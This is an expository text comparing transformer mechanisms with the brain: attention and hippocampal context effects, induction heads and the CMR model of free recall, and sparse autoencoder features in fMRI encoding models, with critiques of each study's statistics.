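In Yan and Hayden's podcast recordings, about a quarter of the neurons responded differently to a noun's meaning depending on the preceding words. This result doesn't explain how the brain combines a word with its context. Transformers do this with attention, and neuroscientists have begun to ask whether human comprehension and memory work in a similar way.

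### A weighted sum of earlier words

An attention head adds a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, proposed that hippocampal neurons follow nearly the same rule. On this hypothesis each word has a canonical response, the pattern of firing it would evoke on its own, and the words before it shift that pattern:

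$$r_t = c(w_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{t,k}\, c(w_{t-k}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the response to word $t$ in its sentence, $c(w)$ is the canonical response to word $w$, and $a_{t,k}$ is the weight of the word $k$ places back.

In a hypothetical pair of neurons, "bank" alone raises the firing of both by 4 spikes per second above baseline, "river" raises only the first, by 6, and "loan" raises only the second, also by 6. If the response to the earlier word is added with a weight of 0.5, "bank" evokes (7, 4) after "river" and (4, 7) after "loan". The two senses get different patterns, so the brain doesn't need to store a separate response for each.

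The team recorded 356 neurons in 10 people with epilepsy as they listened to the same 47 minutes of stories that Yan and Hayden used. Every word in a story is heard in context, so the team could not measure a neuron's canonical response to a word and used static word vectors as a stand-in. They found that a neuron's response to a word reflected both that word's vector and a weighted sum of the vectors of the words before it.

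They then compared these weights with GPT-2's, which they inferred with the procedure they had used on the neurons rather than reading them from the attention heads. This makes the two sets comparable, but the inferred weights blend the many heads in each layer, which attend to different things. At the best layer and window length, the correlation between neural and GPT-2 weights averaged 0.23, which means that one set accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in the other. Choosing the best layer and window probably inflates even this figure. Of the words analysed, 16 percent individually showed a significant match, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance at a 5 percent threshold.

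The correlation matters more than the weighted sum, because a much simpler mechanism also produces a weighted sum. If the brain kept a trace of recent words that faded by half with each new word, that trace would be a weighted sum whose weights depended only on how far back each word was. In attention, the weights depend on which words are there, so "baseball" can get a large weight when the current word is "bat", however far back "baseball" is.

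Even the correlation could partly come from distance. Suppose the fading trace gives the last three words, most recent first, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and an attention head gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. These correlate at 0.74, although the trace's weights don't depend on what the words are. The match supports attention only to the extent that it remains after we remove the average effect of distance from both sets of weights.

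### Word order

The attention formula contains no positions. If we shuffle the earlier tokens, the weighted sum stays the same, so transformers need separate information about where each token stands. Some get it from a simple index, others from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, the 2025 preprint of the hippocampus study, reports both kinds of code in the recorded neurons. Information about a word's place in its clause was partly ordinal, including firing that ramped with position, and partly in the frequency domain. The team estimates that the ramp explains 1.5 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

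Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who reviewed the preprint publicly in *Open reviews* (2026), questioned whether sensitivity to word order implies position codes. Any listener must distinguish "the man chased the dog" from "the dog chased the man". But a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state, ends up in different states for the two sentences without an explicit position code, so such codes are one solution among several. They are also easy to confuse with responses to pitch, speed or kind of word, because speakers tend to change pitch and speed towards the end of a clause, and certain kinds of word come early. Nastase added that sentence boundaries in natural speech are not trivial to find, and the ramp analysis may depend heavily on where the team put them.

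### How a slow topic can look like attention

Nastase found the results compelling overall and welcomed them as a challenge to the view that language processing belongs to a core network that excludes the hippocampus. Nastase's main concern in the review was temporal autocorrelation. Neighbouring words in a story tend to share a topic, and neural activity at one moment tends to resemble activity a moment later.

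A regression can make a neuron appear to combine words when it tracks only the current topic. If each word's vector is the topic's value plus independent noise with the same variance as the topic, a regression that predicts the neuron's activity from the current and previous words will give each word a weight of 1/3, because two noisy clues to the topic are better than one.

If we add the *next* word to the regression, all three get a weight of 1/4. The preprint found that responses were related to upcoming words just as they were to past ones, and presented this as evidence that the hippocampus predicts. A topic neuron would give the same result without any prediction. The preprint also reported that activity reflected several of the language model's likeliest next words at once. Nastase pointed out that those candidates usually have similar vectors, so a neuron related to one of them will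 appear related to the others.

The preprint's statistics gave limited protection against spurious results. The team estimated chance performance by shuffling the words, which removes the autocorrelation in the text but not in the neural activity. Real data can beat this baseline just because the text and the neural activity both change slowly. Nastase suggested shuffling whole blocks of text or shifting the entire text in time, so that the baseline keeps the text's slow changes.

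The choice of test data raises the same problem. If the test words are scattered among the training words, a slow signal carries over between them and improves the score. Nastase credited this warning to Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, whose work appeared in 2026 as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*. Holding out continuous stretches, or a whole story, addresses the problem. The preprint had also refitted its explanatory model on the full dataset, where some overfitting is unavoidable.

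The preprint also reports one effect as z = 0.65 ± 1.5, with p = 0.004, and Nastase asked how an effect could be so significant with a spread twice its size. The figures are consistent if 1.5 is the standard deviation across about 45 measurements. But if those measurements are normally distributed, about a third of them would show an effect in the opposite direction.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with more cautious wording. Its title no longer plays on that of the original transformer paper. "Semantic contextualization" has become "linguistic contextualization", a change Nastase proposed because word position has little to do with meaning. The preprint concluded that the principles of self-attention overlap with the mechanisms of language processing in the hippocampus. Katlowitz and colleagues now describe shifts that resemble attentional reweighting, and they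 warn that slow changes in speech and in neural firing can produce a spurious match.

As a robustness check, the team repeated the analysis on only a fifth of the test data, and the earlier words no longer had a significant effect. The team attributes this to the smaller sample, which is plausible. With a fifth of the data, the standard error grows by a factor of about 2.2, so any effect smaller than roughly 4.4 standard errors in the full data would be expected to fall below the usual significance threshold. The check therefore can't establish whether the effect is real.

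### Long stories

Understanding a story takes more than a sum over the last few words, because a remark may depend on something from ten minutes earlier. A transformer handles this by keeping every earlier token available, up to the limit of its context window. In *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks*, Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether the brain does the same, using fMRI recordings from 219 people who listened to stories. Language models predicted brain activity well only when the text window was no longer than a few dozen words.

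The team then built an alternative that combines the recent words with a summary of everything before them, and updates the summary as the story goes on. In outline,

$$s_n = g(s_{n-1},\, x_n),$$

where $x_n$ is the latest stretch of text, $s_n$ is the summary after it, and $g$ is the updating step. This version predicted activity significantly better in higher-order regions, which process information over long timescales. Tikochinski and colleagues conclude that the brain accumulates context incrementally, unlike a language model that processes a long window in parallel.

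*Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* reports a similar limit in fMRI recordings of conversation, where prediction accuracy first rose and then fell as the language model received more context. The fall alone doesn't show that the brain has lost the earlier material, because a vector computed from a long window may contain so much detail about old text that the regression has trouble finding the relevant part. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, an fMRI study of why language models and brains match, says that people do not retain detailed linguistic representations of what came before, so giving a model the full context could make it less like a listener. The gain from the running summary is better evidence, because older text improves the predictions once it is compressed.

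Incremental accumulation makes a transformer an unlikely model of how people follow a whole story, though people may still use something like attention within the last few words. A running summary is also the core of an influential theory of human memory, and some attention heads work much as that theory describes.

### An induction head on a repeated list

Suppose a language model receives the words "light cat table water light cat". Ordinary English usage doesn't determine the next word, but the list has started to repeat, so a model with an induction head will favour "table". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a pair of heads can do this. In both, a head in an early layer passes information through the residual stream to a head in a later layer.

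For each token, the early head in K-composition records which token came just before it. The vector for "table" then includes the information "preceded by cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head searches for a token with that label, finds "table", and raises the probability that "table" comes next. The K stands for "key" because the early head's output becomes part of the keys that the later head searches.

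In Q-composition, the early head acts at the second "cat", where it finds the first "cat" and fetches its position, 2. The later head uses this position in its query to find the token at position 3, which is again "table". The model first retrieves *where* the word appeared and then what came next, which is close to how some psychologists think people remember lists.

### Remembering a list in any order

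In a free recall experiment, volunteers study a list of words and then say as many as they can remember, in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list (temporal contiguity), and more often one that came after it than one that came before (forward asymmetry). Researchers plot how likely people are to make a jump at each lag, which is the next word's position in the list relative to the word just recalled. After the fifth word, for example, the seventh is at lag +2 and the fourth is at lag −1.

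The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains the curve with a slowly drifting context. The context $t_i$ after word $i$ mixes the old context with an input $t_i^{IN}$ from the new word:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{IN}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}.$$

The drift rate $\beta$ sets how much each word changes the context, and in the simplest version $\rho$ keeps the vector's length at one. During study, the input is just a marker for the word, and the model links each word to the context present when it appeared.

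With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the arithmetic is easy to follow for our four words. Give the context one coordinate per word and a fifth for whatever was in mind before the list:

$$\begin{aligned}
t_0 &= (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1)\\
t_1 &= (0.6,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0.8)\\
t_2 &= (0.48,\,0.6,\,0,\,0,\,0.64)\\
t_3 &= (0.384,\,0.48,\,0.6,\,0,\,0.512)
\end{aligned}$$

The model links "light" to $t_0$, "cat" to $t_1$, "table" to $t_2$ and "water" to $t_3$. If a volunteer recalls "cat", the word brings back a mixture of its own marker and $t_1$, the context in which the volunteer studied it. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the share of $t_1$ in the mixture. Each word's score is the dot product of this mixture with the context linked to that word. If we ignore what remains of the context from before the recall, the scores are as follows.

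| Word | Own marker only ($\gamma = 0$) | Equal mixture ($\gamma = 0.5$) | Studied context only ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| cat (just recalled) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| table | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| water | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The equal mixture gives the human pattern. "Table" is the most likely next word, "water" is slightly less likely, and "light" is less likely still, although it was right next to "cat". The studied context favours neighbours on both sides equally. The forward preference comes from the marker for "cat", which entered the context only after "cat" appeared and so can favour only later words.

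If $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0, each new word completely replaces the old context, and "cat" leads only to "table". The model then recites the list in its original order, as an ideal induction head does.

### Matching attention heads to the recall model

Ji-An and colleagues show that the resemblance goes deeper than this special case. CMR stores its links between words and contexts as a matrix, to which it adds a product $t_{i-1} f_i^\top$ for each studied word $f_i$. When it later looks up a word $f_k$, the result is

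$$\Big(\sum_i t_{i-1} f_i^\top\Big) f_k = \sum_i (f_i \cdot f_k)\; t_{i-1}.$$

This is a sum of stored contexts, weighted by how well each stored word matches the current one. It is an attention head without the exponential step, where the current word is the query, the studied words are the keys and their contexts are the values. This lookup corresponds to the early head in Q-composition, and a second lookup, from context back to word, corresponds to the later head. The algebra is exact, but the context vector takes the place of a transformer's position code and is built differently. CMR has to update its context word by word, whereas a transformer can number all its tokens at once.

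The comparison with trained models is looser. The team gave each model the same randomly ordered list of 100 common words twice and measured each head's attention scores from words in the second pass to words at lags from −5 to +5 in the first. They fitted CMR to each head's curve and called the remaining error the CMR distance. Many heads in GPT-2, the Pythia family, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had a low distance, especially in the middle and later layers. The best-matching heads had fitted drift rates in a range similar to the human one. In the Pythia models, which were saved at many stages of training, the drift rates rose early, when the model's loss on the repeated lists dropped sharply.

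CMR has four adjustable parameters here and each curve has eleven points, so CMR can fit them fairly flexibly. The baseline was a bell curve, also with four parameters. Across 12 models, the top induction heads had average CMR distances of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.97 to 1.0 for the bell curve. But if the error is scaled by the variance across lags, as it appears to be from the formula, a flat line would score exactly 1. A narrow bell curve centered on +1 should easily beat that on a head with a single peak there, so the baseline fits may have gone wrong. A lopsided curve would have been a better baseline anyway.

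The curves also come from raw attention scores, before an exponential step turns them into weights. After that step, the clearest induction head in GPT-2 puts most of its attention on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The gradual, human-like slope around the peak therefore affects the head's output much less than one would expect from the fitted curves.

To test whether the matching heads matter, the team removed the 10 percent of heads with the lowest CMR distance and ran the models on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, a common gauge of how well it uses context. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing the same number of random heads. The effect was clearest in models that used context well to begin with, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B.

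Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that other heads may compensate for the removed ones, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to CMR. The second problem is serious because many of the removed heads are induction heads, which researchers already believed to be important for using context. A useful test would be to remove induction heads that match CMR poorly and see whether performance drops less.

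The study compares attention heads with a theory of human behaviour, not with neurons, using the order in which people recall words. CMR's supporters have suggested that its links might be in hippocampal synapses and its drifting context in the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex, but the match between heads and CMR does not test that. Two systems can also produce the same curve for different reasons. A preference for nearby, later items helps any system that has to continue a sequence from an imperfect memory of it, so training and evolution could both produce that preference without sharing a mechanism.

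### Individual heads and fMRI

Kumar and colleagues tested attention heads directly against brain recordings in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024). They used the vectors that BERT's heads compute from the surrounding words, which they call transformations, taken before they merge into the residual stream. A transformation isolates what a particular head contributes, whereas a word's embedding combines the word with its accumulated context.

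The team used these vectors in encoding models of fMRI responses to stories. The transformations predicted brain activity about as well as the embeddings did, and generally better than static word vectors or traditional grammatical labels. In BERT's earlier layers, they explained more unique variance than the embeddings. Different heads predicted activity in different parts of the cortex, and the heads' order along the main gradients in the brain maps corresponded to their layer and how far back in the text they attended.

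That is good evidence that the information heads gather is present in the language areas. It is weaker evidence of how the brain gathers that information, because a transformation is a rich vector, and an encoding model can use it to predict the response as long as the two correlate. BERT also processes text in both directions, so its heads can use words the listener has not yet heard.

A stricter approach is to leave out the vectors and keep only the attention weights, which show where a head attends but not what information it retrieves. The weights alone still predict responses across much of the frontal and temporal cortex, and in most of these areas they do so better than static word vectors. In speech perception, *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* took the attention weights from each layer of HuBERT, a network trained on sound,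 and defined templates for attention to the same phoneme, the previous phonemes, the same syllable and the previous syllables. These templates can be used to test which kind of context accounts for how well a layer predicts auditory brain responses.

Kim, Singh and colleagues went furthest in isolating induction. Their generalized induction head is a hand-built component that searches the earlier text for a passage similar, but not necessarily identical, to the current one and uses what came next. It improved predictions of fMRI responses to spoken stories over other interpretable models. Because the component does only one thing, we know what produced the improvement, which is rarely true of a head from a trained transformer. But stories return to the same people and places, so any mechanism that remembers earlier passages would benefit.

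### Attention, or sensitivity to relevant words?

When neural weights correlate with attention weights, the brain may be comparing each new word with stored ones and retrieving the best matches, or the brain and the model may both be responding to the words that matter. A listener who hears "bat" in a story about baseball will be influenced by "baseball" under any theory of comprehension. Training also teaches a language model to attend to the relevant words, because they help it predict. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* found that word meaning accounts for most of the similarity between language models and fMRI responses in the language network. If that holds for the hippocampus, a shared focus on meaningful words could explain much of a correlation of 0.23.

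Katlowitz and colleagues inferred GPT-2's weights without looking at its attention heads, so the same procedure should work on a recurrent network without attention. If that network's weights match the neurons equally well, the match is evidence about language rather than attention.

Recordings from single neurons can also detect retrieval as it happens. The closest example so far is concept cells that fire for a person and fire again at a later "she", because the pronoun brings back something specific from earlier in the text. PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns* reports that participants were more likely to identify the right person when the cell was strongly active at the pronoun. This links the retrieved content to comprehension, which no correlation with attention weights has done, but it doesn't show how the brain chose whom to retrieve. The hippocampus also can't be essential to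 most language comprehension, since people with hippocampal damage keep most of their language, although some have trouble working out whom a pronoun refers to.

Other recordings are evidence against context effects in single cells. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned stories about familiar people and places. The researchers could decode from the neurons which person or place a story involved, but not which story it was, and fewer than 1 percent of the initially unresponsive neurons reacted to a particular combination. "Context" here, as in the picture experiment by Bausch and colleagues, meant the story or the task, so the same neurons could still be sensitive to the last few words. But these results make it risky to assume that hippocampal neurons generally combine an item with its context.

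Induction makes a sharper prediction that researchers could test with concept cells. A patient would hear a list of familiar names in random order, then hear the same list again. If the hippocampus does something like induction, the cell for the third name should begin to fire when the second is repeated, before the third is spoken. An exact induction head would retrieve only the third name. CMR would also retrieve nearby names, the fourth somewhat less strongly than the third and the first more weakly still, in roughly the same proportions as in the equal mixture for "table", "water" and "light".

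## Why sparse features replace dense embeddings in models of brain responses

An encoding model can predict a brain response well from a language model's vectors without showing which property of the words mattered. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* reports a study in which 19 volunteers listened to stories in a scanner. The researchers represented each word by 300 numbers from word2vec, a static model. With one weight for each number at each of 59,421 voxels, the encoding model had nearly 18 million weights. It predicted responses to speech, but its weights are hard to interpret because the 300 dimensions came out of automatic training and have no labels.

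Researchers call such embeddings dense because nearly every dimension has a nonzero value for every word. In a sparse representation, each word has nonzero values on only a few of many dimensions. If each dimension stood for one recognisable thing, a voxel's weights would show what the voxel responds to.

### Different weights, identical predictions

Suppose two embedding dimensions have the same value for every word in the stories a volunteer hears. The table shows what three different pairs of weights predict for one voxel. The last word in the table, "orbit", never occurs in the stories.

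| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Weights 3 and 0 | Weights 1.5 and 1.5 | Weights 5 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncle | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| walk | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| gravel | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| orbit | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

A researcher who got the weights 3 and 0 would conclude that dimension 2 is irrelevant to this voxel, while one who got 5 and −2 would conclude that dimension 2 suppresses it. Testing on a new story can show which weights are right only if the story includes words like "orbit", for which the two dimensions differ.

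Ridge regression returns 1.5 and 1.5 because that pair has the smallest sum of squares (4.5, compared with 9 and 29). The penalty, not the brain data, determines which pair is selected. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn against reading weights as contributions when predictors are correlated or the fit includes a penalty. Both conditions hold for most encoding models of language.

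Real embedding dimensions rarely match perfectly, so ordinary regression has one best set of weights, but noise can largely determine them. If two dimensions correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated dimensions, and researchers would need roughly ten times as much scanning to estimate the weights equally well. The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate, so predictions can be good even when the individual weights are inaccurate.

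Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, trace the difficulty to superposition. Because the directions of the concepts overlap, different combinations of concepts can lead to the same predictions. The triangle of three features in two dimensions is an exact case. Its three directions add up to zero, so

$$w_1 = -(w_2 + w_3).$$

A voxel with the weights (1, 0) could therefore be one that concept 1 excites, or one that concepts 2 and 3 both suppress. More scanning would not help, because even perfectly known weights on the two dimensions don't determine a unique set of weights on the three concepts.

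### Turning word vectors into concept atoms

Zeng and Gallant's solution, the Sparse Concept Encoding Model, converts each word's dense embedding into a longer list of numbers before any regression. The numbers are mostly zeros and never negative, and each gives the strength of one learned "concept atom". As with an SAE, the goal is to rebuild the embedding from the atoms with as little total activity as possible.

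In the triangle example, both restrictions help make the answer unique. Concept 1 alone, with strengths (1, 0, 0), gives the vector (1, 0). The strengths (0, −1, −1) give the same vector, but the ban on negative values excludes them. The strengths (2, 1, 1) also give this vector without any negative values, but the sparsity requirement excludes them because their total activity is 4, compared with 1 for concept 1 alone.

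Researchers next fit an ordinary encoding model with one weight per atom instead of one per embedding dimension. The two descriptions of the voxel now predict different responses to a word with only concept 1. The word changes the response if concept 1 excites the voxel, but not if concepts 2 and 3 suppress it. If the atoms correspond to recognisable concepts, researchers can read directly from a voxel's weights which concepts excite or suppress it.

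Zeng and Gallant tested the model on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. It predicted the responses as well as conventional dense models did. They also used it to separate overlapping cortical maps for time, space and number. These concepts are hard to distinguish in a dense embedding because a word such as "long" can describe both a road and a wait. They then compared the maps of different concepts and found structured similarities among them.

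Equal accuracy is enough if the aim is to describe voxels in words, but it isn't evidence that the cortex uses these atoms. The atoms could in principle have predicted better, because computing them from the embedding is a nonlinear step. Suppose a voxel responds equally to any of the triangle's three concepts, and not at all when none is present. Three atom weights can easily fit this voxel, but no weights on the two original dimensions can, because the predicted effects of the three concepts always add up to zero. If many voxels behaved like this, the sparse model should have predicted responses more accurately than the dense one.

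Sparse features have improved predictions in vision. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that replacing the neurons of artificial networks with SAE features typically raised the networks' measured similarity to each other and to brains. They argue that two systems can represent the same features but look different because each combines them differently in its neurons.

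Concept atoms also don't remove correlations that come from the stories themselves. People say "three weeks ago" and "at six o'clock", so atoms for number and time will often be active together even if the dictionary separates them perfectly. The problem is worse in fMRI because "three" and "weeks" usually fall within the same scan. Mapping number separately from time therefore requires enough passages that mention one without the other.

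Another limitation is that the atoms don't depend on context, so "bank" has the same atoms whichever kind of bank the speaker means. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) tested Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 atoms on fMRI responses to 200 sentences. The dictionary predicted the responses less well than a model with SAE features from a language model's residual stream, which do depend on context. But that model also included surprisal and drew on a much larger dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from context.

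### Regions that seem to use the same dimensions

Mixed dimensions can also hide differences between parts of the brain. In *Back to the Feature* (2026), a workshop paper, Kleinman and Goldstein studied ECoG recordings from people listening to a spoken narrative. They argue that a single score for the match between a language model and the brain shows that the two are related but doesn't explain what relates them, so they examined which embedding dimensions contributed to the match. Different cortical regions and time windows appeared to use much the same dimensions, but Kleinman and Goldstein concluded that this uniformity was an artefact of polysemantic dimensions.

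The earlier pair of polysemantic neurons, $A = f_1 + f_2$ and $B = f_1 - f_2$, can produce the same artefact if we treat $A$ and $B$ as embedding dimensions. Suppose a temporal region follows only $f_1$ and a frontal region only $f_2$. Then

$$f_1 = 0.5A + 0.5B, \qquad f_2 = 0.5A - 0.5B.$$

In both regions, each dimension has a weight of size 0.5. Comparing only the sizes of the weights would therefore make the regions look the same, although they respond to different features. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ as the predictors, each region has a nonzero weight only on the feature it responds to.

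Kleinman and Goldstein therefore used an SAE to separate the features, then selected among them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This time the selected features differed between the superior temporal gyrus, a strip along the top of the temporal lobe that is important for speech, and the inferior frontal gyrus. They also differed between the periods before and after a word began.

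The regional result is plausible, and the toy case shows why a dense analysis could miss it. But an SAE is not the only way to find the difference in the toy case. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are at right angles, so a comparison that kept the signs and treated each set of weights as a whole would have found it. Researchers could also test whether a model fitted to one region predicts responses in the other. If these dense comparisons reveal the same separation, the SAE's contribution is to identify what the difference consists of.

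The difference in timing is harder to interpret. Activity before a word begins may reflect prediction but, as with the hippocampal recordings, it may also reflect a slowly changing topic. A feature for passages about hospitals stays active across many words, whereas a feature for plural nouns changes from word to word. Different features could therefore predict activity better in early and late windows simply because some last longer. Comparing features that persist for about the same number of words would help test this.

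### How Lasso selects features

Ridge regression and Lasso differ only in how they penalise weights. With $n$ measurements, Lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t \big(y(t) - \hat{y}(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and both they and the brain response are scaled to the same variance. Let $c$ be a feature's correlation with the response. Ridge shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so a weight is zero only if $c$ was already zero. Lasso subtracts $\lambda$ from the size of $c$ and sets the weight to zero if nothing is left. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature with a correlation of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a correlation of 0.15 gets a weight of zero.

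Correlated features make this selection unreliable. For the two identical dimensions in the first table, the weight pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all give the same predictions and a Lasso penalty of 3, so which one Lasso returns depends on details of the software.

A small difference between correlated features is enough to decide which one Lasso selects. Suppose two features correlate with each other at 0.95, and with a voxel's response at 0.30 and 0.29. With $\lambda = 0.2$, Lasso gives the first a weight of 0.10 and the second exactly zero. If the responses come from 200 sentences, noise shifts the gap between the two correlations with the voxel by about 0.02 in either direction, twice the size of the gap. Even if 0.30 and 0.29 are the true values, repeating the experiment would reverse their order about a third of the time. The researcher would then report a different feature, with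 almost no change in accuracy.

Lepori and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They first discarded features with little relation to a voxel's response, used Lasso to select from the rest, and refitted the selected features with ridge regression. (Refitting helps because Lasso shrinks the weights it keeps, here from 0.30 to 0.10.) To test stability, they split their sentences in half and ran the selection on each half. For each voxel, they divided the number of features selected in both halves by the number selected in either. The average was 0.24 for one group of voxels and 0.19 for another. Two lists of 18 features, the average length in their main analysis, would share about seven features at 0.24 and six at 0.19.

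That is far more agreement than choosing at random from 32,000 features would produce, but too little to support a detailed account of any single voxel, since most of the features on its list would change with different sentences. Results pooled across many voxels were much steadier. Lepori and colleagues counted how many voxels in each group had each of the 19 most common features, and these counts correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 between the halves.

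The same comparison matters for Kleinman and Goldstein's result. Lasso can select different features from different recordings of the same region, so it can also select different features for two regions that respond to the same things. The further the overlap in selected features between regions falls below the overlap between two halves of one region's recordings, the stronger the evidence that the regions differ.

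Repeating the selection on many random subsets of the data and keeping only the features chosen consistently can make it steadier. Singh, Antonello and colleagues used this method, called stability selection, in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (2025). Their features didn't need to be labelled afterwards, because each was the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. Language models answered 606 such questions for every ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories, and stability selection reduced the set to 35. The answers to those 35 questions predicted held-out fMRI responses with an average correlation of 0.097 across three people, 13.9 percent better than a much larger set of word-embedding features.

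Stability selection also has difficulty with near-duplicate features. If two almost identical features are each selected in half of the subsets, a rule that keeps only features selected at least 60 percent of the time will discard both. It is safer to group such features and measure how much accuracy falls when the whole group is removed. In the first table, removing either dimension alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both eliminates it. This approach follows the general advice of Kriegeskorte and Douglas to compare the predictions of several models instead of interpreting the weights of one. Grouping gives a less specific description, such as "words about family" instead of "words about uncles".

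### Whether the dictionary is the right one

Even a perfectly stable selection can only choose from the features in the dictionary. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), sparse coding can recover the true features, apart from their order and scale, if few enough of them are active at once. But finding the sparsest description is a hard optimisation problem with many local optima, and a practical method may settle on any of them. SAEs can also learn different features from the same data, according to the title of a study cited in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026).

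*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the design of an SAE also affects which concepts it finds. Each design has built-in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, and the SAE misses concepts that don't fit them. For example, some concepts need several dimensions instead of a single direction. The paper introduces an SAE that allows for such cases, and it found concepts that the others had missed. If a voxel responds to a missing concept, the model will put weights on whichever available features correlate with it, and those weights may look easy to interpret even though none of the features represents that concept.

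Larger dictionaries reduce the risk of missing something but make the regression harder. The language model used by Lepori and colleagues has 2,304 residual-stream dimensions, and their larger SAE turns these into about 32,000 features, of which roughly 11,000 were active on at least one of the 200 sentences. Rare features are a particular problem because the weight of a feature active in only two sentences depends on the brain's response to those two, including its response to anything else they have in common.

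Lasso handles the excess of features by assuming that only a few matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain–LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also applies SAE features to fMRI, where a single voxel covers so many neurons that it could easily depend on many features at once. With a strong enough penalty, Lasso still selects only a few features for such a voxel, so the number selected is not evidence of how many the voxel responds to.

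## What sparse features find in the brain's language areas

Two fMRI studies from 2026 use SAE features to describe what the brain's language areas respond to. These areas lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left, and become active when people hear or read language. Lepori and colleagues analysed the responses of eight people to 200 unconnected sentences and selected a few features for each voxel. Guo and colleagues analysed eight other people's responses to about six hours of stories each and sorted thousands of features into broad types. Both studies found that features related to meaning predict much of the response. The first study is more convincing because its main results recur in other recordings, while several figures in the second are inconsistent with one another.

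### A dictionary that keeps its general features

As an ordinary SAE's dictionary grows, its general features can stop responding to some of the examples they should cover, a problem researchers call absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on female words, including "she", "her" and the name "Lily". When the dictionary had 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a new feature for that name had taken over.

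The sparsity penalty encourages a general feature to stay silent when a more specific one is active. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length one for "female" and "Lily", so that the model's vector for the name is $a + b$. A dictionary with a feature along each direction rebuilds this vector with strengths of 1 and 1, a total activity of 2. If the "Lily" feature points along $a + b$ instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors a dictionary in which the "female" feature is silent on "Lily".

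A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, counters this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. Its reconstruction loss adds up the errors at several cut-offs $m$:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_d + \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i.$$

Suppose the first group contains the "female" feature but not the "Lily" feature. On the input "Lily", the group's squared error is 1 if the "female" feature is active, because the group misses only $b$, and 2 if the feature is inactive, because the group misses both directions. The early features therefore come to represent properties that many inputs share, and later ones add detail.

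Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. On a task about the first letters of words, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations, 70 percent instead of 72 percent.

Lepori and colleagues used an existing dictionary for the same model, which Chanin and colleagues (2025) released in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*. It has 32,768 features, with cut-offs at 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Lepori and colleagues studied layer 12, where the dictionary explains about 73 percent of the variance.

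### Predicting responses to 200 sentences

The brain recordings come from *A Two-Dimensional Space of Linguistic Representations Shared Across Individuals* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers heard each two-second sentence three times in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnetic field than the common 3-tesla type. The repetitions let the researchers estimate a noise ceiling for each voxel.

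For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues started with the 8,000 features most strongly related to its response. Using four fifths of the sentences, they selected from these features with Lasso and refitted the selected ones with ridge regression. They scored the predictions on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once.

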